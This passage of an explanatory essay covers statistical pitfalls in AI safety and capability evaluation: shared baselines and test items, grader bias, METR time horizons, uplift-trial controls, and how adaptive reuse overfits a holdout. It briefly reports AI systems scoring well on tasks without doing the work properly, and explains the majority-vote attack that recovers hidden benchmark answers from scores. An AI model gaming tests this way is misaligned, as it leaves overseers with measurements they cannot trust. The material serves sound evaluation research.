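With one answer per item this is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. With ten it is 0.04 / 0.052, or about 0.77. If the developer reuses the old model's stored answers as well, half of the sampling noise is also common to both runs, and the correlation becomes

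ρ = (v + s/2R) / (v + s/R),

which is 0.625 with one answer per item and about 0.88 with ten. The table shows how often two equally bad models would pass the second comparison if they had already passed the first by chance.

| What the second comparison reuses | Answers per item | Correlation | Chance of passing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (new items, new answers) | any number | 0 | 2.5% |
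| Items | 1 | 0.25 | about 8% |
| Items and the baseline's answers | 1 | 0.625 | about 27% |
| Items | 10 | 0.77 | about 40% |
| Items and the baseline's answers | 10 | 0.88 | about 56% |

Rerunning a comparison on the same items tests little besides whether sampling noise produced the result. Collecting more answers per item reduces that noise, which makes each comparison more precise but the rerun less useful as a check. With thousands of answers per item, almost no sampling noise would remain, and the second comparison would repeat the first.

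Developers can make the same mistake with error bars. If they run a model several times on one set of items and measure how much its score varies, they capture only the sampling noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this noise alone. In the example with ten answers per item, this method would give a standard error of 0.49 points instead of 1.02. A test with an intended type-1 error rate of 2.5% would then have an actual rate of about 17%.

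Making the model less random does not help either. Lowering a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, can make it give nearly the same answer every time, but this consistency does not show how the model would perform on other items. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can also turn sampling noise into variation between items, which cannot be averaged away by collecting more answers to the same items. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found the same shift in real data on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variation came from sampling, and at 0.2, most of it came from the choice of questions,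 while the total stayed about the same.

Adding new items reduces both kinds of error. With 10,000 answers from each model, the standard error is 1.02 points for 1,000 items answered ten times each and 0.57 points for 10,000 items answered once each. Repeated answers are a reasonable substitute only when new items are expensive or sampling noise is large.

The model-by-item effect is not always an error. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where the aim is for people to know those particular answers. A developer who cares only about 50 specific dangerous requests can treat them as the whole item population, leaving sampling noise as the only uncertainty. But safety claims are usually about how a model will behave in situations nobody has written down.

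### How large the model-by-item effect is

The values of v and s above are illustrative, and the correlation depends heavily on their ratio. Wang measured both kinds of variation across many tests and a very large number of model pairs, and found that sampling noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling. This would make v less than a quarter of s, and the correlation between reruns less than 0.2 with one answer per item and about 0.7 with ten.

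The ratio was much lower for two models that began training from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a software test, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the sampling error, so v would be about 1/36 of s. The correlation between reruns would then be 0.03 with one answer per item and 0.22 with ten. Closely related models tend to do badly on the same items, so there are fewer differences for an unusual set of items to exaggerate. Reusing items should therefore be less of a problem when a developer compares neighbouring versions of one model than when a leaderboard compares models from different companies.

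Wang's data come entirely from tests with correct answers, and it is not yet known whether safety tests behave the same way. The model-by-item effect may be larger in safety tests, because companies train their models to treat particular topics differently. If a model always refuses questions about weapons but readily gives medical advice, its failure rate will depend on how many items of each kind the test includes.

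Repeated runs on long tasks also give more consistent results than simple models predict. METR, a research non-profit, measures how well AI systems perform long tasks without help. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined every case where an AI had attempted one of METR's tasks repeatedly. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if success depended only on the AI and the length of the task.

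Some of that excess must come from tasks that are harder or easier for every AI than their length suggests, and paired comparisons remove this part. The rest comes from tasks that suit some AIs better than others. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model estimates the difficulty of each task separately but still needs a term for agreement between one AI's repeated attempts. It gives less weight to cases with many attempts because they "carry redundant information".

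### Errors from the grader

Many safety tests use another AI model to grade whether an answer was deceptive or harmful. If the grader is too strict about one scenario, it will lower both models' scores, and the error will cancel when they are compared, just as item difficulty does. But an error will not cancel if it depends on which model wrote the answer. For example, a grader might rate confident answers as more honest, which would favor the new model if it writes more confidently than the baseline.

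Suppose this lowers the new model's measured failure rate by two points when the true rates are equal. With 1,000 items and ten answers per item, the standard error is about one point, so the new model would pass the 1.96 threshold about half the time. With 10,000 items, it would pass almost every time. Collecting new answers or even using new items does not remove the error, much as recruiting more people does not correct a laboratory fault in a genetic study's shared controls.

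*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference beyond chance points to a fault in the sampling, scoring or statistics. The test would not detect a grader that favours one model's style, because both samples have the same style. Evaluators need a second grader with different faults to detect that bias.

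METR scores its tasks automatically, and an AI can sometimes score well without doing the work properly. METR looks for such cases using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged attempts before deciding the score. The scoring method can also affect how capable AI systems appear in general. In separate work, METR found that measured performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

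Changing the grader between evaluations can also distort the comparison. If a developer stored only the old model's scores, and the grader has since become stricter, the new model will look worse than it is. If the developer also stored the old model's answers, the current grader can grade both models' answers. This makes the grading consistent, but the old model's sampling noise remains.

### Ten models against one baseline

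Developers and leaderboards often compare many models with the same baseline. Suppose ten new models are exactly as safe as the baseline model, and an evaluator tests each against it at the one-sided 2.5% threshold. The evaluator will find 0.25 false improvements on average (10 × 2.5%) whether or not the comparisons share a baseline, but sharing one changes how those errors are distributed.

| Ten comparisons with no true differences | Separate baselines and items | One shared baseline |
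|---|---|---|
| Average number of false improvements | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 22% | 14% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Chance of three or more | 0.16% | 2.6% |

With equal numbers of answers from every model, the correlation between any two of the ten comparisons is 0.5, as it was in genetics when the groups were the same size. Usually the baseline's score is close to its true value, and all ten comparisons are fairly safe. But if the baseline's measured failure rate happens to be two standard errors too high, each of the ten models has about a 22% chance of seeming better, so about two typically will. Sharing a baseline therefore makes the evaluator less likely to make any mistakes but more likely to make several at once.

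Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they are compared with the same baseline on the same test items. If three companies' new models all beat the same old model, all three results could be flukes because the old model scored low by chance. With separate baselines and items, three flukes would be very unlikely.

Running the baseline again for each comparison only partly solves the problem. With one answer per item, this reduces the correlation between comparisons from 0.5 to 0.125. With ten answers per item, the correlation is still about 0.38, because the baseline does unusually well or badly on the same items each time. Collecting extra baseline answers once and storing them takes less computation and also helps. With ten answers per item from the baseline and one from each new model, the correlation falls to about 0.25 and the standard error falls from 1.79 points to 1.46.

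Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. *Dunnett's test* compares several treatments with one control group and limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of making at least one type-1 error among all the comparisons. For ten treatments and equal groups, keeping that chance at 2.5% means raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.72. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the 2.5% equally among the ten tests, requires 2.81. Dunnett's threshold is lower because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons that share a control group.

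### The debate over shared controls in medicine

Drug researchers share control groups for the same reason geneticists do. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* notes that more than 1,500 cancer treatments were in clinical development, far too many to test separately with the available patients and money. A *multi-arm trial* tests several treatments against one control group. A *platform trial* also adds and drops treatments over time.

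*Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example in which a second treatment joins a trial partway through. Two separate trials would need 936 patients, with 234 in each group. In the combined trial, each treatment is compared with its own group of controls, but some patients belong to both control groups, which produces a correlation of about 0.32 between the two comparisons. To limit the family-wise error rate to 2.5%, the researchers would have to raise the significance threshold from 1.96 to about 2.23, and each group would need 274 patients to keep the same power. The combined trial would then need 922 patients, only 14 fewer than two separate trials, because the stricter threshold would offset nearly all of the reduction from sharing controls.

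Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* describes the disagreement as being about whether a multi-arm trial should limit the chance of making any error across its comparisons, or count as several ordinary trials run side by side. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, take the second view when the treatments are distinct. They argue that correction should not be required, since two unrelated drugs tested in separate trials would not need it.

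Practice is divided along similar lines. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* found 23 trials that made multiple treatment comparisons. Nine of the 15 trials of related treatments, such as different doses of a drug, allowed for the multiple comparisons in some way, compared with two of the eight trials of distinct treatments.

The ten-model example gives some support to Molloy and colleagues, since the shared baseline made at least one false improvement less likely than ten separate tests would have. But it also made three or more false improvements about 16 times as likely, which matters if a single decision depends on all the results.

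Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how the results will be used. If ten companies each want to know whether their own model is safer than a common baseline, the error rate for each comparison is what matters. If one company tests ten candidates and plans to announce an improvement if any of them passes, it has ten chances to be wrong and should use a method such as Dunnett's test. In both cases, the comparisons share a baseline and test items, so agreement between the ten results is not independent confirmation.

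### Human completion times at METR

The baseline can be human performance instead of an AI model. METR reports a *time horizon* for each AI, the length of task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The length of a task is the time a skilled person takes to do it, so every AI's result depends on the same human measurements.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. These attempts covered 148 of the 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. For tasks with successful human attempts, the official length was the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times. The method fits a curve in which the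 AI's chance of success depends on

β (log h − log t),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's time horizon and β describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

If every recorded human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every AI's time horizon would also double. The ratio between any two time horizons would still be correct, and so would the estimate of how quickly they are growing. But a claim that some AI can do two-hour tasks would be wrong, and testing more AIs against the same human times would never reveal the error.

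The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for AIs, and Kwa and colleagues note that an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the time horizons together. They were therefore more confident in the growth trend than in any single result. Their estimate that time horizons doubled every 207 days had a margin of error of about 19%, while an individual AI's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

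A shared error cancels only if it affects both AIs equally, and errors in the human times may not. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR's figures imply that averaging two successful attempts would put 80% of task lengths within about a factor of two of the true length. But many tasks have few successful attempts. Among the longer tasks in Kwa and colleagues' study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

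The same winner's curse that exaggerates genetic effects probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. This matters most for the strongest AIs, whose time horizons depend on those tasks. METR's rough correction reduced the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but made no substantial difference for AIs before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, the same human measurements give roughly accurate time horizons for older AIs but overstate those of the newest, which would make recent progress look faster than it was.

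METR's published confidence intervals do not include this source of error. METR also calculates them separately for each AI, so they are a poor guide to whether one AI is better than another. Much of the uncertainty in each interval comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both AIs, so two intervals can overlap widely even when one AI did better on nearly every task. A paired comparison would show the difference more clearly.

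Opus 4.6 also shows a large model-by-item effect. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours using all the tasks, and about 7 hours without the roughly 15% that are public. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86 and 100% of the time. Contamination was one possible cause, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR noted that the model seems to be especially good at optimisation, which these tasks involve.

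Rerunning Opus 4.6 on the RE-Bench tasks would almost certainly have produced the same high scores, but it would not have shown whether five optimisation tasks were too many for a suite of about 230 meant to represent software work in general. That question concerns the item population, so only different tasks could help answer it.

The number of relevant tasks can be very small. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading AIs' time horizons fell in 2025. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure was just inside the old confidence interval, so the choice of tasks could explain the change. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed.

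Human times are harder to measure for longer tasks. By 2026, the suite had grown to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them relied on an expert's estimate because there were no valid timed attempts. METR's next update, in November, added tasks that would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America described the human times for these tasks as estimates (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR had earlier found that estimates were noisier than timed attempts, so errors in the shared baseline may be larger for these tasks than for the original ones.

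### Control groups in uplift trials

An *uplift trial* measures how much an AI system helps people do something, usually by randomly giving some participants access to it and comparing them with a control group. Governments and developers use these trials to judge, for example, whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon. Recruiting a control group is expensive, and the developer will soon have a newer model to test, so it is tempting to reuse the old one.

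The published trials with available details had their own comparison groups. METR (2026) describes a trial in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to have either access to language models or only the internet, and had them do laboratory work for eight weeks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined. Neither account mentions a control group reused from an earlier study.

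For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Fifteen of the 16 studies discussed were randomised trials that compared people with and without access to a language model. One researcher said that testing another model would mean recruiting a new group of participants, because a human study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun". Companies and governments do not publish every trial, however, and some unpublished trials may have reused a control group.

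If a developer reused a control group, a useless model that had seemed helpful in the first trial would have about an 18.5% chance of passing again, as in genetics studies with groups of equal size. A control group of eight to ten people can also easily be unusual.

Reusing a control group would also be a problem because what people can do with a computer changes from year to year. Genetic studies largely avoid this because people's DNA stays the same for life. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that even the same group of people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models. A control group from 2024 might do worse than a group recruited today only because free tools have improved, and the developer would wrongly credit the difference to the new model. Yi, Zhang and colleagues describe the same danger in medicine in *Testing for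 treatment effect twice using internal and external controls*. Controls from outside a trial can reduce its cost but may differ from its patients in ways that nobody measured.

Paskov and colleagues report support for standard types of control group, such as an agreed set of tools for academic researchers. Standard types would make separate trials easier to compare without making them depend on the same participants.

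New control groups are becoming harder to recruit. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20% in early 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August to see whether newer tools had changed this. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who agreed were probably people whom AI helps less, so the experiment likely underestimated AI's benefits. METR could not simply reuse its older measurements instead, because it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have attracted different people.

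One alternative is to give the comparison group an older AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of model-training software run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. With this design, nobody has to work without AI, and both groups work on the same task, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result.

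Evaluators can't separate a model's average performance from the model-by-item effect with a single task. Fable 5 may be better at research in general, or it may suit this particular task. Adding participants would reduce the noise from differences between people, but only more tasks could distinguish those explanations. Evaluators who used the same task for every new model would also be tempted to keep the Opus 4.6 group's results as a permanent baseline. Later comparisons would then share both the task and the baseline participants, so a quirk of either could make one model after another look like an improvement.

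## How repeated feedback uses up a test set

Developers rarely leave a model alone after testing it. They look at the score, change the training data or the instructions, and run the same items again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an exact definition of this kind of reuse for machine learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see how they score on hidden answers. Reuse is adaptive if each model may depend on all the earlier models and their scores:

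model t = rule(model 1, score 1, …, model t − 1, score t − 1).

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a model begins to depend on the test set as soon as a team changes the model in response to a test score. This is true whatever rule the team uses to choose changes, from "keep every change that raises the score" to a researcher's hunch.

Questions can be adaptive too. Suppose an evaluator notices that a model lies more often in scenarios about money, and then checks the same scenarios to see whether large sums make the model lie even more often. The evaluator chose this question because of a pattern in the data, so the same data cannot give an unbiased answer to it.

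### Models chosen in advance

Without feedback, one test set can serve a great many models. Suppose a developer settles on k models before anyone draws the test items, then scores them all on the same n items. For any one model, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that its score is more than e away from its true average across the item population:

P(error greater than e) ≤ 2 exp(−2e²n).

The *union bound* extends this to all k models. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than e is at most 2k exp(−2e²n). This is true even though the models share the same items, because the union bound does not require independence. If the developer wants this chance to be no more than d, solving for n gives

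n ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²).

To score 1,000 models within three percentage points, with at most a 5% chance that any score misses that margin, the developer needs about 5,900 items. A single model would need about 2,050, and a million models only about 9,700. The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so each tenfold increase in models adds about 1,280 items.

### The step that fails

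Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the developer chose the model without any information about which items were drawn. In that case, an unusual set of items is as likely to lower the model's score as to raise it. A developer who uses earlier scores on those items to choose a model is more likely to pick one that those particular items happen to suit.

The guarantee would still hold if the union bound covered every model the developer might have ended up with, but there are far too many. On a test with 1,000 items, a score can take 1,001 values, so ten scores have about 10³⁰ possible histories, and each could lead to a different next model. After k scores on a test with n items, there are (n + 1)ᵏ possible histories. The formula takes the logarithm of this number, k ln(n + 1), so the number of items needed now grows roughly in proportion to k.

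For 1,000 adaptively chosen models and the same three-point margin, this argument requires nearly nine million items. Giving every model its own fresh test set would take only 5.9 million, so the guarantee is useless here. That alone does not prove that scores become inaccurate, but a simple attack shows that they do.

### The majority-vote attack

If the correct answers to a test of n yes-or-no items come from coin flips, no classifier can be right more than half the time on fresh items. Suppose a contestant submits k classifiers that answer at random and sees each one's score. The contestant then reverses all the answers of every classifier that scored below one half, and builds a final classifier that takes a majority vote on each item. Blum and Hardt describe a version that discards the low-scoring classifiers instead of reversing them, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls their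 procedure the majority attack.

Scoring a classifier +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one shows why the attack works. If the answers are random, the total over n items follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of √n. Reversing the answers of classifiers with negative totals makes those totals positive, which raises the average total from zero to √(2/π) × √n, or about 0.8√n. The average advantage per item is therefore about 0.8/√n. With 1,000 items, the classifiers answer an average of about 51.3% of the reused items correctly.

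That advantage is tiny, but the vote adds it up across all k classifiers. On any one item, the sum of their votes has a mean of about 0.8k/√n in favour of the right answer and a standard deviation of about √k. The mean is therefore 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above zero, and the majority is right with probability

Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The table gives the results for 1,000 items, along with what the contestant would get by simply submitting the best of the k random classifiers again.

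| Random classifiers submitted | Best single classifier, reused items | Majority vote, reused items | Either one, fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 56% | over 99% | 50% |

Choosing the best classifier uses the luck of only one submission, and the best of 10,000 is not much luckier than the best of 100. The majority vote combines a little luck from every submission, so a contestant with 10,000 submissions has effectively worked out the hidden answers from the scores alone.

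The first k submissions are not adaptive, since the contestant could have written them in advance. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound correctly predict that, with 95% probability, none of 1,000 such classifiers will have a score on a 1,000-item test more than 7.3 points from its true accuracy. The final vote is the only adaptive submission, and its score is 29 points above its true accuracy.

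A larger test set delays the problem. 5,900 items were enough for 1,000 fixed models, but they keep the final vote's score within three points of its true accuracy for only about 50 random submissions. After 1,000 submissions, the vote scores about 63% on those items.

Blum and Hardt ran their version of the attack on simulated data with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 to calculate the public scores and keeping 8,000 for a final test. The final classifier's public score kept improving as submissions increased, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. The contestant did not need to know which labels counted towards the public score. The attack works even with rounded scores, as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels used to calculate them. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, which runs many of these competitions, rounded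 to five decimal places.

A developer can unintentionally do something similar to submitting random answers. Suppose they test 100 small changes to a model's instructions, one at a time, and none has any real effect. They keep the changes that seemed to help and combine them. Each change passed partly because it happened to suit the test items, so the combined version may collect many of these small advantages.

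The effect is probably weaker for real models than for random classifiers. Random classifiers make unrelated errors, so each submission reveals something new about the answers. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so developers can accumulate fewer lucky gains from repeated feedback. Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle competition with nearly 1,800 submissions and found little overfitting. The attack therefore shows how far scores can drift from true performance, but it doesn't establish how far they drift in practice.

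### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew about a similar problem long before machine learning competitions existed. In 1983 David Freedman generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, and treated one column as an outcome and the other 50 as possible predictors. None of the predictors had any connection with the outcome. Freedman fitted a regression with all 50, kept those that looked at all promising, and fitted a second regression to the same data using only those. The second regression appeared to show a real relationship.

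Freedman repeated this only ten times. In *Freedman's paradox*, Alexej (2017) repeated it 1,000 times, keeping predictors with a p-value below 0.25. The average p-value for the regression as a whole fell from 0.50 to 0.011. The F statistic, which should be about 1 when the predictors are useless, rose from 1.05 to 3.28.

With 50 useless predictors and 100 rows, a regression will appear to explain about half of the variation by chance, and the first regression did. The second used only about a quarter of the predictors, so it should have appeared to explain about 12% by chance. It appeared to explain 31% because the first regression had been used to select the predictors that happened to match the outcome in those 100 rows.

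This is the majority-vote attack in another form. The first regression shows which predictors happen to fit the data and in which direction, as the scores do for random classifiers, and the second combines them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a simplified example in which the two calculations match exactly. An analyst has n samples of k unrelated attributes, each with a true average of zero. The analyst adds up the attributes, giving each one the sign of its sample average, and scales the total to a standard deviation of 1. The true average of this combination is zero, but its expected average in the sample is √(2/π) × √(k/n), or about 0.8√(k/n), the same as in the attack.

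Error bars from the second regression do not reveal the problem. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, simulated 40 rows of data with 20 useless predictors. They used stepwise selection, a common automatic method that adds and removes predictors according to their p-values, and kept predictors with p-values up to 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals for the chosen predictors contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time. With a stricter cutoff of 0.05, the intervals would never have contained zero, because a predictor passes that cutoff only if its 95% interval excludes zero.

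Selection also distorts real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a weak true effect of 0.05, its average estimate after selection was 0.168, more than three times the true value. They stress that stepwise selection is only an example, and that most methods that choose a single best model from a small dataset and then draw conclusions from that model alone would produce similar results.

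### How many questions a test set can answer

Theorists study a more general version of the problem, in which an analyst asks a series of questions. For each question, the analyst assigns every possible item a value between 0 and 1 and asks for the average over the whole item population. A model's failure rate is one such average, and Dwork and colleagues note that correlations and many other common statistics can be put in the same form. The problem is to find how large n must be for someone who holds n random items to answer k of these questions, all to within e.

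If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, n needs to grow only with log k, as the Hoeffding calculation showed. If the questions are adaptive and the answers are exact averages over the n items, n must grow in proportion to k, because the majority-vote attack produces an error of about √(k/n)/π while that error is small. Keeping the error below e therefore takes at least k/(π²e²) items, or about 113,000 for 1,000 submissions and a three-point margin. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the answers can reduce this growth from k to the square root of k.

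| How the analyst gets answers | Items needed, roughly | Effect of asking 100 times as many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact answers | log k / e² | A fixed number of extra items |
| Adaptive questions, noisy answers | √k / e + 1/e² | Up to about 10 times as many items |
| Adaptive questions, exact answers | k / e² | About 100 times as many items |

These formulas leave out constants and, for adaptive questions, logarithmic factors, so they show how fast the required number of items grows, not how many a particular test needs. The formula for noisy answers is new. For about a decade, the best general method needed roughly √k/e² items. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced this to √k/e + 1/e², where the second term is the number of items needed to answer even one question. They published the results in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on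 Insertion-Deletion Streams* and checked them in Lean, a computer proof checker.

Methods for answering adaptive questions have little room for further improvement. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions from n samples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², so answering k questions requires n to grow at least as fast as √k. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses the n² limit to work out how often AI benchmarks can be reused.

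Both proofs describe an analyst who asks questions about items to work out which ones are in the test set. They use a technique for catching film pirates. A distributor can give each customer a copy with slightly different hidden marks, so that the marks in a pirated copy reveal who leaked it, even if several customers mixed their copies together. Similarly, the analyst designs questions that give different items different patterns of values. Accurate answers must reflect the values of the items in the test set, so over many questions they reveal which items those are. The analyst encrypts the questions so that whoever answers them can read only the values for items they hold.

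Once the analyst knows the items in the test set, they can easily get a misleading result from it. For example, they could ask what share of items are on their list. The answer is 100% in the test set but close to zero in a large population. With a test set of n items, Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² questions to identify each item, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman found a set of questions that identifies nearly all the items after about n² questions in total.

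The proofs assume that secure encryption is possible, which most computer scientists believe, and that there are far more possible items than items in the test set. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genome-wide studies, which may have hundreds of patients and millions of genetic positions. Safety scenarios written in ordinary language should also meet the second assumption easily, because even a short paragraph can be written in an enormous number of ways. When the number of possible items is limited, slower methods can answer far more than n² questions, but the general-purpose ones take time proportional to the number of possible items. If each item contains enough detail, the n² limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

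Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any method that doesn't use randomness after roughly n questions, so answering close to n² questions from such an analyst requires noise. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a method can generate something close enough to random noise from the data itself and still answer about n² questions.

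All these limits concern the worst case. Steinke and Ullman's analyst knows the whole item population and chooses every question to expose the test set, which no ordinary developer does. A developer can ask many more than n² questions without harm if earlier answers hardly affect which questions they ask. But a developer who can read the test items does not need n² questions to identify them, so the limits offer little reassurance about public benchmarks.

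### Why there is no corrected threshold

Shared controls and adaptive reuse both make later results depend on earlier ones, but with shared controls, geneticists can calculate the correlation from the group sizes and raise the threshold to allow for it. A confirmation study follows only one round of selection, and the correlation stays the same however many variants the researchers test.

With adaptive reuse, the error can grow with each round, and calculating it would require knowing the developer's rule for responding to each score. The majority-vote attack produces a very large error that is easy to calculate, because the contestant follows a simple rule with a single adaptive step. A developer who works on a model for months takes many such steps and could not write the rule down, because they would have to specify in advance what they would do after every possible score, and then after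 every score that followed. For example, they might add training examples if the model deceives users in 18% of scenarios, and abandon the approach if it does so in 25%.

The people who run the test know even less. Blum and Hardt note that a competition's organiser cannot tell in advance which methods contestants will use, how complex their models will be or how many they will submit. Hardt and Ullman make the same point about data analysis in general, and add that so much adaptivity makes it nearly impossible to describe an experiment precisely beforehand. Statisticians have traditionally corrected for this flexibility by counting all the analyses a researcher might have run if the data had been different. Dwork and colleagues say this may be possible in a simple study but is often impractical in a complicated one. If the developer's rule is unknown, a guarantee has to hold for every rule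 the developer could follow, including the majority-vote attack.

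## Methods for reusing a holdout safely

An evaluator can limit how much scores reveal about the test items, even though it cannot control how a developer responds to those scores. If each score depends very little on any single item, the developer can still learn how well a model does across the population of items, but learns too little about the specific sample for attacks like the majority-vote attack to work.

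### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers had already worked on a similar problem. A hospital might want to publish statistics about its patients without revealing anything about any one of them. A procedure is *differentially private* if replacing any single item in the data barely changes the probability of any result. Write S and S′ for two datasets that differ in one item, M for the procedure and O for any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

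P(M(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) is in O).

With ε = 0.03, replacing one item can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.03.

To see why this prevents overfitting, suppose a developer chooses a model using only private replies about a test set. If the evaluator had swapped item 17 for a new one before the developer began, the developer would have chosen each possible model with almost the same probability. Item 17 would not have influenced that choice, so it would count as a fresh item. The model's expected score on item 17 must therefore be almost the same whether or not the item was in the test set. The same is true of every other item, so with ε = 0.03 the average gap between reused and fresh items is at most about three percentage points.

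Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this idea into a method for protecting holdouts. The argument above limits only the average gap, but they proved that large gaps are also rare if the whole process of choosing a model is ε-differentially private. In that case, the chance that the model's score on n reused items differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 6 exp(−ε²n). A three-point margin with a 5% chance of error then requires about 5,300 items, compared with 2,050 for a model chosen in advance.

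Anything a person works out from private replies alone is also private. The guarantee therefore holds even though developers don't choose models by a private procedure. It covers any rule they might follow, including hunches formed over months that nobody could write down, as long as the replies are their only contact with the items.

Each reply uses up some of the protection. The usual way to make an average private is to add *Laplace noise*, which is random and usually small but occasionally large. One item can change an average over n items by at most 1/n, and noise of scale σ hides a change of that size with ε = 1/(σn). With 10,000 items and noise of about one percentage point, each reply adds 0.01 to the total ε, so three replies add 0.03. With 100,000 items, the developer could have 30 replies for the same total. For long sequences, a more careful calculation shows that the total grows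 roughly with the square root of the number of replies, which is how noisy answers reduce the number of items needed from k to √k.

The evaluator has to balance accuracy on the test items against protection from overfitting. Exact scores offer no such protection. Replying "50%" to every question would prevent overfitting completely, but the replies would be useless. Adding a moderate amount of noise makes each reply slightly less accurate for the test items but much safer to act on.

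An evaluator can also limit what a developer learns, without adding noise, by keeping replies short. If the evaluator answers only yes or no, 20 replies have about a million possible histories, and each history leads to one model. The union bound then gives the same guarantee as if the developer had fixed a million models in advance, so about 9,750 items are enough for a three-point margin. This approach is called *description length* because it depends on how many bits it takes to write down the replies.

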